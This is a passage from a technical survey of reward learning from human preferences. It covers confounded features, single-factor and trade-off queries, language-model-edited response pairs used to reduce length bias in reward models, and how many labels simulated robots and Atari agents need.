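Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing the pairs by calculation is a better remedy, using six small grid worlds with confounding built in. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water is correlated with success. In the other three, a detail such as the goal's position or the key's colour is the same 90% of the time. Each method had a limit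 of 300 or 600 queries, depending on the task.

Neither information gain nor volume removal was significantly better than random pairs on any task. In the simplest world, the average return was 12.9 with random pairs, 7.3 with information gain and 14.7 with volume removal. These differences mean little, because each method had only five runs and the standard deviations were 8 to 10. Returns varied so much because the reward model learned the real goal in some runs and learned to reward the coincidence in others.

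Chen and colleagues' method sorts behaviours into a ranked chain and infers extra comparisons from the order. It had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but its advantage over random pairs was significant at the 5% level on only one task. In one test, random pairs needed about 1,500 labels to give results as consistent as the chain gave with 300 queries.

In the example with the slow robots, information gain would be highest for a comparison between a slow, close robot and a fast, distant one, because the four rewards predict different answers. Finding this comparison requires a stock that contains such a pair and a reward model that represents slowness and clearance as separate possibilities. Chen and colleagues used a fixed stock in which at most a tenth of the behaviours had low rewards, and a neural network that had to learn what the reward depended on. Either could explain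 why choosing queries by information gain helped so little.

### Single-factor and trade-off queries

If the features are known, the obvious remedy is a single-factor query, which pairs two behaviours that differ in only one feature. If the speed is the same in both clips, the reward gap is $w_2$ times the difference in clearance, so speed can't explain the choice.

The answer mainly reveals the sign of the weight. If the person picks the robot that stays farther away, clearance is probably good. How good is harder to tell, because a person who cares a little and a person who cares a lot both choose the same clip. Comparing two weights takes a trade-off query. If $A$ makes 1 metre more progress and $B$ has $c$ metres more clearance, the gap is

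$$w_{\text{progress}} - c\,w_{\text{clearance}}$$

When both weights are positive, a choice of $A$ suggests that a metre of progress is worth more than $c$ metres of clearance. Varying $c$ narrows the range of possible ratios between the weights. For example, someone who chooses the clearance at $c=1$ and the progress at $c=0.25$ probably values a metre of progress at between 0.25 and 1 metres of clearance.

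Neither kind of query can replace the other. The table gives the information gain from one answer in two situations. In each situation, there are two equally likely possibilities for the weights on progress and clearance.

| Pair | Weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | Weights are (1, 2) or (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m more progress, same clearance | 0.72 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 3 m more progress, 3 m less clearance | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

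The single-factor query establishes whether the person likes or dislikes the features but gives little information about which matters more, and the trade-off query does the reverse. Designers often already know whether people will like or dislike a feature. For example, few people want a robot to brush against them. In such cases, most of the useful questions are trade-offs.

In principle, single-factor queries could also measure the ratio of the weights. If people choose an extra metre of clearance 88% of the time and an extra metre of progress 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives weights of 2 and 1. But this assumes that people choose less consistently only when a feature matters less to them. If progress is harder to judge by eye, choices about it will also be less consistent, and its estimated weight will be too low. In a trade-off query, the point at which people are indifferent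 doesn't move if they overestimate progress as often as they underestimate it.

Isolating features also costs information. Suppose there are $k$ features, each can differ by one unit, and answers stay near 50/50. With single-factor queries, only one answer in $k$ bears on any given weight. If instead all the features differ in every pair, with their directions varied independently, every answer bears on every weight. The squared errors after $n$ labels are then

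$$\text{one feature at a time: } \frac{4k}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{all features at once: } \frac{4}{n}$$

With seven features, single-factor queries need seven times as many labels as queries that vary all seven. Changing several features at once confounds their effects only if they always change together, and a set of pairs that mixes the directions of change avoids this.

Designers of choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical products, face the same decision. They use the term "overlapping levels" when both products have the same value of a feature, and "partial profiles" when a question involves only a few of the features. Overlap makes a question easier but loses information about the features that stay equal.

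Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more consistently people answer the easier question. The formulas assume that people answer both questions equally consistently, but a person comparing two clips that differ in seven ways may lose track of some of the differences.

It isn't always possible to build pairs that isolate a feature. The software can instead show an ordinary pair and ask the person which feature decided their choice, or tell them beforehand which feature to attend to.

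### Asking which feature decided the choice

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* adds a second question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. The answer is another piece of evidence about the weights. When the weights are positive, the model assumes that the chance of naming a feature grows with its weight times the difference between the behaviours:

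$$P(\text{feature } f) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f |x_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i |x_i|}}$$

Here $x_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify the right feature. Suppose two clips differ by a metre in both progress and clearance, which have weights of 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, a person names clearance 73% of the time. Asking about features helps even when they are confounded, because the answer depends on how the weights compare, not on their sum. With seven features, the answer can also carry up to 2.8 bits, while a choice between the two clips carries at most one.

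The researchers tested this on driving styles, with seven features that included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. They simulated up to 40 queries for each of 20 true rewards. Reward models trained with the extra question assigned significantly more probability to the true reward, and cars trained on them scored higher on that reward. The advantage shrank towards zero as the simulated people became worse at naming features.

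Letting simulated people skip the feature question when they were unsure also helped. For one true reward, the belief that the weights were close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers built the possibility of skipping into volume removal, the rule they used to choose questions, that belief fell to 0.23. They had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and suspect that it interacts badly with volume removal.

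In a pilot with a few human participants, the researchers estimated how consistently people chose the better clip, using a coefficient that multiplies the reward gap between the two clips. The coefficient was 5.65 when the comparisons came with feature questions and 1.6 when they didn't. At a reward gap of 0.5, these values correspond to choosing the better clip 94% and 69% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the pairs were easier. Their rule chose pairs that differed in very few features, so that the feature question would have a clear answer. For near ties, the information in an answer rises with the square of consistency, so an increase from 1.6 to 5.65 gives each answer about 12 times as much information. If the easier pairs explain the increase, this gain would more than offset the sevenfold loss from varying one of seven features at a time. However, the estimate comes from a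 handful of people, and the queries didn't strictly isolate one feature. Having to name a feature may also have made people look more carefully, as the participants tended to believe.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each type. They then watched cars using the two learned rewards in ten new situations, and chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. This comparison tested the resulting behaviour, not just the accuracy of the weights. The study used the same number of queries of each type, but those with a feature question took more effort because each asked for two answers.

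Naming the features that matter also implies that the others don't. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create extra labels. Suppose a person prefers a slow, distant robot to a fast, close one and says that only the distance mattered. The software swaps the two speeds to produce the pair that was missing from the stock, and records that the person would also prefer a fast, distant robot to a slow, close one.

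In the linear model, the feature differences are $(x_1, x_2)$ in the original pair and $(x_1, -x_2)$ in the new one, where $x_2$ is the feature the person left out. When both pairs are labelled with the same choice, the combined loss is smallest when the weight on that feature is zero. If someone names only one of six features, swapping the other five in every combination turns one labelled pair into as many as 32.

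The extra labels are only as accurate as the inference behind them. Someone who mentions distance may also care about speed, but not enough to mention it, and the swapped pairs will then push the weight on speed towards zero. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values in the pair shown, rather than assuming that the feature never matters.

One experiment used imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. The queries asked which mushroom the person preferred, and which value of each feature they preferred. With simulated answers, the full method needed fewer comparisons than choices alone, especially when only one feature affected the reward. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where people had described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 picked out the features they mentioned.

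The researchers then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each of three kinds of query, and each answered 30 queries. Again the full method learned the reward best. The researchers gave participants formulas for tastiness and trained them to calculate scores, instead of asking about their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can report which features a known formula uses, but real preferences may be harder to explain.

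People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found the task more frustrating than people who only chose a mushroom. People who compared features and also described the important ones showed no significant increase in time or frustration. There is no obvious reason for an extra task to save time, and each group had only 12 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Telling the person what to attend to

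The queries described so far rely on the person to notice what matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people often can't attend to everything. Someone guiding a robot arm by hand may concentrate on keeping a coffee cup upright and not notice how close the cup passes to a laptop.

Their method detects this from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the person controlled the cup's angle carefully, the angle will be about the same every time, while the distance to the laptop will vary. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software first simulates behaviours that optimise each feature and behaviours that ignore it, then checks which kind the demonstrations resemble. A language model removes features that nobody would care about, such as the distance to an apple.

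High variation still has two explanations. In the model of demonstrations, each feature's influence is how much the person cares about it multiplied by how much they attended to it. If the product is zero, the person may be indifferent to the laptop, or they may have been looking at the cup. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, just as more clips of slow, distant robots can't separate speed from distance. Merker and colleagues have the robot identify which feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations.

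In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers replace the new demonstrations with paired comparisons. Their method changes the robot's starting belief by keeping what the demonstrations showed about features the person controlled well, holding the weights of irrelevant features near zero, and discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about neglected features. A robot that chooses questions by information gain then tends to pick pairs that differ in the neglected features, because it is most uncertain about their weights. Without the correction, the robot may be confident that the laptop doesn't matter and ask about other features first.

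The simulations used a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated person neglected one or two of the relevant features in ten demonstrations. The score was the average true reward of the 20 behaviours that the learned reward rated highest.

Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected belief scored an average of 13.0% higher than standard active selection after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the simulated person had neglected both the distance to a human and whether the utensil pointed at that human. This was the best result from many combinations and query counts, so it is a poor estimate of the gain to expect in a new task.

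Another method kept the uncorrected belief but chose the questions expected to be most informative about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the method that corrected the belief, so much of the improvement seems to come from discarding a misleading initial belief rather than from the choice of questions.

The method can also begin each query with an explanation that the robot is uncertain about one feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and a request to focus on it. The software then assumes that no other feature influenced the choice, so the query works like a single-factor query even if the two behaviours also differ in other ways.

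It also has the same weakness. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score fell as the number of queries grew. The answers showed that the feature mattered, but not how much it mattered relative to the others. As the robot became more certain about the neglected feature, that feature's weight grew and the other weights shrank, because the method limits the overall size of the weights. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected feature becomes clearer, which would mean moving from single-factor to trade-off queries, but they haven't tested this.

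In a test of the basic method, 12 people compared simulated behaviours in the coffee task. Each person answered 20 queries for each of the four combinations of standard or corrected belief, with or without explanations. After ten queries per task, both the corrected belief and the explanations had significantly improved the learned reward ($p<0.001$ for each). Each helped about equally on its own, and using both gave a benefit greater than the sum of the two ($p=0.002$).

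Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

These are large effects for a study of this size, but the conditions were favourable. A simulated person supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers told the software which features that person had neglected, so the study didn't test how well the method identifies neglected features. In the simulations, wrongly marking a well-demonstrated feature as neglected made the robot's first choices worse. The researchers also told participants to keep the robot away from the laptop, so a participant who focused on the distance to the laptop had only one sensible answer. The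 study shows that people can direct their attention when asked, but not that the method would discover a preference the designers didn't already know.

Answering comparisons seems to require less physical effort than giving demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand of answering comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group rated that of guiding a robot by hand at 31.7. Ratings of overall workload were also lower for comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference could be due to chance.

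### Unknown features, interactions and impossible pairs

All of these methods need a list of features. A single-factor query holds constant only the features someone has measured. If clips with more clearance also have a quieter motor, and noise isn't on the list, the software will attribute any preference for quiet to clearance. Asking people what decided their choice could uncover the problem, but only if they can give an answer that isn't on the list. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* also requires features that people understand, which rules out most of the numbers inside a neural network.

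Sometimes the missing feature is a combination of the available ones. In Itch Scratching, the reward model's inputs included the contact point, the force and the previous position, which together determine whether the robot has scratched the itch. The model failed to learn this combination even with more data and a larger network. When Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating whether a scratch had happened, performance improved greatly.

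The effect of one feature can also depend on another. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. Suppose the reward is

$$r = w \times \text{distance} \times \text{heat}$$

When the stove is off, a query that varies only distance has a reward gap of zero, and repeating it would suggest that distance doesn't matter. When the heat is 1, the same difference in distance produces a gap of $w$ times that difference. Learning that the effect of distance depends on heat takes single-factor queries at more than one heat level. If ten other features could each be on or off, there would be 1,024 combinations to check.

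*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses queries about one named feature across different situations. A person sees two states of the robot and says which is better with respect to that feature, such as distance from the stove, or that the two are equivalent. When the stove is off, the two states are equivalent no matter how close the robot is to it. A neural network learns from these answers how the situation changes the feature's importance, and the reward model then uses the adjusted feature.

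They report that, with simulated people, the method reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries as methods that learn the effect of context implicitly, and was up to 15% more accurate with 5 to 10 queries. These figures exclude the 100 other queries that every method had already learned from in the experiment with one context-dependent feature. Their method could use all 100 on that feature because it assumed that people could say which one it was.

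Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring separately about colour, size or bounce. Asking this person which feature decided the choice would produce an answer that isn't useful.

It can also be impossible to build a pair that differs in only one feature. A robot that swings wider around a person travels farther, so it has to take longer or move faster. In a kitchen task from *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot carried a knife past a stove and a cat. The direction of the blade varied widely and had little to do with the distances to the stove and the cat, so the stock had plenty of pairs that differed in blade direction. Even random queries were enough to make up for demonstrations that had neglected it. Paths that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer. When the demonstrations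 had neglected either distance, a robot trained with standard active selection still carried the knife too close after ten queries.

A simulator can show behaviours that would be dangerous on a real robot, so the participants in the coffee study watched simulated clips. Written responses are easier to alter than robot behaviours, but changing one quality of a text without changing others is still difficult.

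If two features can't be separated in anything the system could do, it doesn't matter which one the reward gives weight to. A robot that can only be slow when it is distant will behave the same under all four rewards in the first table. The danger comes from features that happen to be correlated in the stock but that training can separate, as it did with joint speed and reaching the target in Reacher. In Feeding, a useful single-factor query would have shown one spoon just in front of the mouth and another equally far behind it.

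## Isolating one attribute in written responses

Nobody has a complete list of the features of written responses, whereas a robot's designers can list its features, such as speed and clearance. The features people do name for written responses, such as accuracy, tone and length, are hard to change separately.

Suppose someone asks what temperature water boils at. One response is "100°C at sea level". A longer one adds that the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 300 metres of altitude. A person who picks the longer response may want the extra fact, or may just like longer responses. If the longer response is more informative in most pairs, length and informativeness are confounded, and a reward model can learn to reward length.

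A pair matched for content might compare "100°C at sea level" with "Great question! When it comes to water at sea level, the boiling point is 100°C". Both contain the same fact, but the second is friendlier as well as longer, so a person's choice could reflect either tone or length. If two responses are matched for length and one has fewer facts, the remaining words are usually padding, so the pair differs in padding as well as content.

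### Editing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, in which a language model writes the missing pairs by editing the responses in an existing pair along attributes that should matter. The method doesn't require a list of the attributes that shouldn't matter.

Their worked example is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred response explains how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected response has the same two rows with less explanation, and refers to a "Table 1" that isn't there. The preferred response has about 135 words and the rejected one about 64, so length alone would predict the label. Crome then works as follows:

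1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and both responses and names five attributes that matter: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. For each attribute, it lists things that would raise or lower it. For accuracy, one of these is a correct account of how greenhouse gases trap heat.
3. It writes a worse version of the preferred response for each attribute, with instructions to change nothing else. In the accuracy edit, the gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat. The software labels the original as better.
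4. It writes a better version of the rejected response for each attribute, and the software labels the new version as better.
5. It checks whether each edit changed only the intended attribute. Nine of the ten edits passed. The failure was an attempt to make the rejected response more concise.
6. The software takes pairs of responses, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

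The table shows how these pairs bear on length. The word counts are approximate, and the last row is an illustration.

| Pair | Label | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Fuller response is better | 135 and 64 |
| Preferred response and its accuracy edit | Unedited response is better | 135 and 123 |
| Preferred response and its conciseness edit | Unedited response is better | 135 and 218 |
| Original pair under a question about boiling eggs | Tie | 135 and 64 |

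A reward model that scored longer responses higher would correctly predict the label of the original pair, but it would be wrong about the conciseness edit, where the longer response loses, and about the tie. The accuracy edit removes most of the difference in length, so the reward model has to use another difference to predict the label.

### Teaching indifference with ties

For a tied pair with reward gap $g$, the loss is

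$$\text{tie loss} = -\tfrac12\left[\ln\sigma(g)+\ln\sigma(-g)\right]$$

This counts the tie as half a vote for each response. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. If the reward model scores the longer response 2 points higher, the loss is 1.13, and training narrows the gap. (The combined loss in the paper has a minus sign that would widen the gap instead, presumably a misprint.)

When the prompt asks how to boil an egg, two responses about global warming are equally unhelpful, however accurate or complete they are. They still differ in length and style, so a tie between them trains the reward model not to reward those differences in themselves. This may not fully generalize, because a neural network could learn to ignore length when a response is off-topic and still reward it when the response is relevant.

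Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. In one version, the language model rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the preferred one but keep its own style. This is the closest of their designs to a pair matched for content, but the match isn't exact, so the tie may teach the reward model to ignore a real difference. Another version pairs a response with a paraphrase of itself, but paraphrasing can also accidentally change the meaning.

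### What the edited pairs changed

The researchers started with about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They discarded edited and tied pairs whose labels an ordinary reward model already predicted to within 0.2. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original. They compared Crome with a reward model trained only on the original pairs, and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs by mixing in responses to other questions.

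The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. All three use the Bradley–Terry loss and start from the language model Gemma-2-9B. reWordBench changes the pairs in RewardBench in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding an irrelevant web address. Its creators hadn't released it, so the researchers rebuilt it from the description.

| Training pairs | New UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench |
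|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 74.6 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 69.8 |

Training on the edited pairs made almost no difference on new pairs from UltraFeedback, as one would expect if the new pairs contain the same coincidences as the training data. The improvement appeared on other data, and most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions. On RewardBench's "Chat-Hard" category, Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM.

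The researchers also trained reward models that read both responses together and pick one, without scoring them separately. With these models, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench grew from 2.0 to 5.3 points. When the researchers used them to compare different mixes of training data, edited pairs without ties gave worse results than any version with ties. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties matched for content did so on reWordBench.

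Better rankings also led to better choices among new responses. Gemma-2-9B wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt in RewardBench, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 judged the picks. With 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. With four responses, the figures were 28% and 14%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided cases in both settings, and both figures were higher with 32 responses because there were fewer ties.

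The safety results are less encouraging. In a test with harmful requests, choosing from 32 responses instead of two raised the share of successful attacks from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, with a smaller rise, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with Crome.

Gemini wrote and checked the edits, and software labeled the edited pairs by rule, with no human labelers. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, although the paper calls the dataset human preference data. The experiment therefore shows that the design of the pairs changes what a reward model learns, but it does not measure how much human effort the design would save.

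Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes a good response. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Dataset size doesn't explain the gain, because Crome and RRM used similar amounts of data.

### Edits that change too much

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, edited pairs let a reward model find the attributes that matter even among a huge number that don't. The part of their error bound that depends on the irrelevant attributes grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 irrelevant attributes to 10,000 raises it by about 40%. The proof assumes that an edit changes no irrelevant attribute.

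The global warming example shows how hard it is to change only one attribute. To make the preferred response less concise, Gemini added an explanation of why clearing forests causes warming. The original text says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, and the addition says that it reflects sunlight the trees would have absorbed. The edit therefore introduced a contradiction, but it still passed Gemini's check. Cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest, so the original was already wrong. The clarity edit passed too, although it deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases cause warming, which Gemini had also listed as part of completeness.

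In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a way to cancel some of these unintended changes when measuring what existing reward models reward. Rewriting each response to be longer or shorter is a better way to measure the effect of length than comparing the average rewards of long and short responses, which may differ in many other ways. This holds only if the rewriting changes nothing else.

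To test this, researchers chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, so that the two features were confounded. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it started with a vowel, and fixed the typos without being asked. One review that began "It wsa great to see" had a reward of −7.6, and its rewrite, which began "Great to see", had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

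The solution is to rewrite the review twice and compare the two rewrites. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great to see", and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the comparison correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference to the reward. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became more and more negative.

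The cancellation requires that the unintended changes be the same on average in both directions, and that their effect on the reward simply add to the effect of the attribute. Fixing typos meets the first requirement, because GPT-4o does it whichever way it is rewriting.

Other changes happen in only one direction. In one of their examples, GPT-4o made a response about a criminal justice degree more negative by changing a list of what the degree is able to do into a list of what it is "unable" to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the tone positive again. The method attributes the whole difference of 0.070 to tone, although the negative version also makes a different factual claim. Length has the same problem. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens one, the effect of those facts on the reward doesn't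 cancel out.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several reward models from 2024 that were then near the top of RewardBench. They estimated much smaller effects of length than simple averages had given, and argue that much of the reported "length bias" may have been an artefact of measurement. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including its preference for length. The correction reduced this preference by less than it first appeared to, and may have led the model to penalise complexity. Srivastava and colleagues later cited unintended edits as a reason to add ties, which can teach a reward model to ignore whatever an edit changed by accident.

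### Separating attributes inside the reward model

Another approach changes the reward model instead of the pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal summary of a response into two parts. One part, with 128 numbers, determines the reward, and the other, with 512, is meant to hold everything irrelevant to the reward, such as length.

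Four pressures shape this division during training:

- The reward has to predict the labels from the 128 numbers alone.
- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- The two parts together have to be enough to reconstruct the original summary.
- A small extra network tries to predict the labels from the 512 numbers, and training changes them so that it fails.

This needs no edited text and adds little training time (6.5 hours instead of 6.2 in one experiment). For dialogue, the labels were human choices from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. For mathematics, a correct solution counted as better than an incorrect one.

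To test sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the average rewards. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for their reward model, 0.14 when they removed the division into two parts, and 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods set up to ignore length. But the solutions were to different problems, and harder problems may need longer solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Reber and colleagues warn about this kind of simple average. In a separate test, the researchers edited only the final answer of a solution, and their model's reward changed more than the other models' did.

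To test sycophantic phrasing, the researchers planted a correlation in the training data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds, so it did not predict which response was preferred.

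An ordinary reward model's accuracy on the test pairs was 59.2%, compared with 70.6% when it was trained and tested without the phrase. The divided model's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. Two methods that used knowledge of the phrase scored about 67%. These results are good evidence that the divided model resists one fixed phrase, but real sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, is more varied and harder to separate from content.

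It isn't clear why the method works so well here. The labels alone don't show that the phrase is irrelevant. The phrase predicts them better than almost anything else in the text, so one would expect training to move it out of the 512 numbers and into the part that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone is an open problem in general. They prove that their method can find the relevant part under certain conditions, but a new dataset may not meet them. Edited pairs provide evidence missing from ordinary labels, because they include cases where the confounded features don't vary together.

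### Which edited pairs to show people

People could write the edits as well as judge them. Reber and colleagues mention a 2022 benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as whether the reviewer liked the ambience. But writing a careful edit takes much longer than choosing between two responses, so it would make sense to have a language model write most of the edits and people judge them.

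Many of Crome's pairs wouldn't be worth that time. Nearly everyone would choose the correct explanation of global warming over the one about a brighter sky, so a rule can supply that label. People's answers would be more informative where attributes conflict. For example, one edit could make a rejected response more complete, and another could make the same response more concise. Comparing the two edited responses would be a trade-off query, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

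Two versions of one text may also be quicker to compare than two unrelated responses, especially if the software highlights the changes. But highlighting could make people give a small change more weight than they would in ordinary reading. To find out whether edited pairs save effort, researchers would have to time people on both kinds of pair and compare the reward models trained on each.

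## Control tasks learned from tens to thousands of answers

Simulated robots and video games are convenient for measuring how many answers training needs because each comes with a true reward, such as the distance a robot runs or the score in a game. Researchers can hide this reward, train the system on comparisons, and then use the reward to measure the result. Training has taken from 50 to 50,000 answers, depending on the task, how the system gathers experience, and whether the reward model is trained from scratch.

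### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They removed clues to the goal, for example by blacking out the score. They also let attempts continue after a robot fell over, since ending them would have given the system information about falling.

People answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the method, but one of the researchers answered the queries for two of the robot tasks. In separate runs, a simulated labeller always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

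With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task, except for a robot called Ant, which did better with human labels. The instructions told people to prefer an upright robot, and Ant learned this better from their answers than from the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

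With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, which makes trial and error easier.

The games were harder. On Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 simulated labels gave results close to training on the true score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the system improved a lot but did not match training on the true score. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. On Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the system trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, while the score counts only cars passed. Each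 human result comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of these differences.

The researchers also taught behaviours that have no ready-made reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves, which took about an hour per behaviour.

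### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. These tests used only simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

In one test, the reward model learned from each clip's exact total reward instead of from comparisons. An exact score contains more information than an exact comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in scale, which made them hard for a neural network to predict. In the games, the researchers had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, and neither format was consistently better. Because the scores and comparisons were both exact, the advantage on the robot tasks did not come from noise in human ratings. It would add to any benefit from people comparing clips more accurately than they score them.

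Replacing clips of 1.5 seconds with single frames made the robots much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons.

The last of these tests concerned active selection. The original method chose the pairs on which three reward models' predictions differed most. Random pairs sometimes did as well, and on some tasks active selection made the results worse. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation.

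### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot moves at random. Its first clips all show similar twitching, and a person who compares two of them can't tell the robot much. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed this by letting the robot explore before asking anything. During this phase it earns a made-up reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r_{\text{explore}} = \ln\left(\text{distance to the } k\text{th nearest state seen so far}\right)$$

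A state is a description of the robot at one moment, such as its joint angles and speeds. If the robot has often been in similar states, the distance to them is small and so is the reward. After 10,000 steps with this reward, the robot's clips show more varied and coherent movement, so a person can choose between them.

PEBBLE's second change was to reuse old experience. The 2017 method trained the robot only on its latest behaviour, because an outdated reward model had scored its earlier behaviour. PEBBLE keeps everything the robot has done and recalculates all the scores whenever the reward model changes. A new answer can then change the scores of thousands of old movements, and the robot can learn from them again without repeating them.

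With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in teaching Cheetah to run and the two-legged Walker and four-legged Quadruped to walk. An updated version of the 2017 method didn't match its own equivalent trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. On Quadruped, recalculating old scores improved PEBBLE's results significantly, and exploring first improved them further. Adding exploration to the 2017 method also helped on Walker and Quadruped.

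The researchers again taught some new behaviours themselves, using one-second clips. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. However, both were demonstrations by researchers who knew their system well, and nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale. Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200 answers.

Another 200 human answers corrected a fault in a standard reward, under which Walker could earn the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After training on these answers, Walker used both legs.

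Simulated robot arm tasks took many more labels. On six tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pressing a button, PEBBLE also did as well as training on the true reward, but it took 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer and up to 50,000 on some tasks. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017, 50,000 answers would take 42 to 69 hours. Many of these tasks have stages. People can't express a preference about where a block should go until the arm has learned to grip it, so they may first answer many queries about failed grips.

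### Starting from other tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) cut the number of labels by training the reward model on other tasks first. Opening a window and opening a drawer both involve reaching for a handle and moving it, so a reward model trained on those tasks has less to learn about opening a door.

They used a technique called meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. For each old task, the software takes the current starting weights, adjusts them slightly to fit that task's labels, and measures how well the adjusted model predicts the labels. It then changes the starting weights so that the adjusted models do better:

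$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_{\psi} \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_{\psi} L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the starting weights, $L_i$ is the loss on the labels for task $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the two adjustments. Each time new answers arrive on a new task, the software returns to the starting weights and fits all the answers again. Continuing from the most recently fitted weights worked less well.

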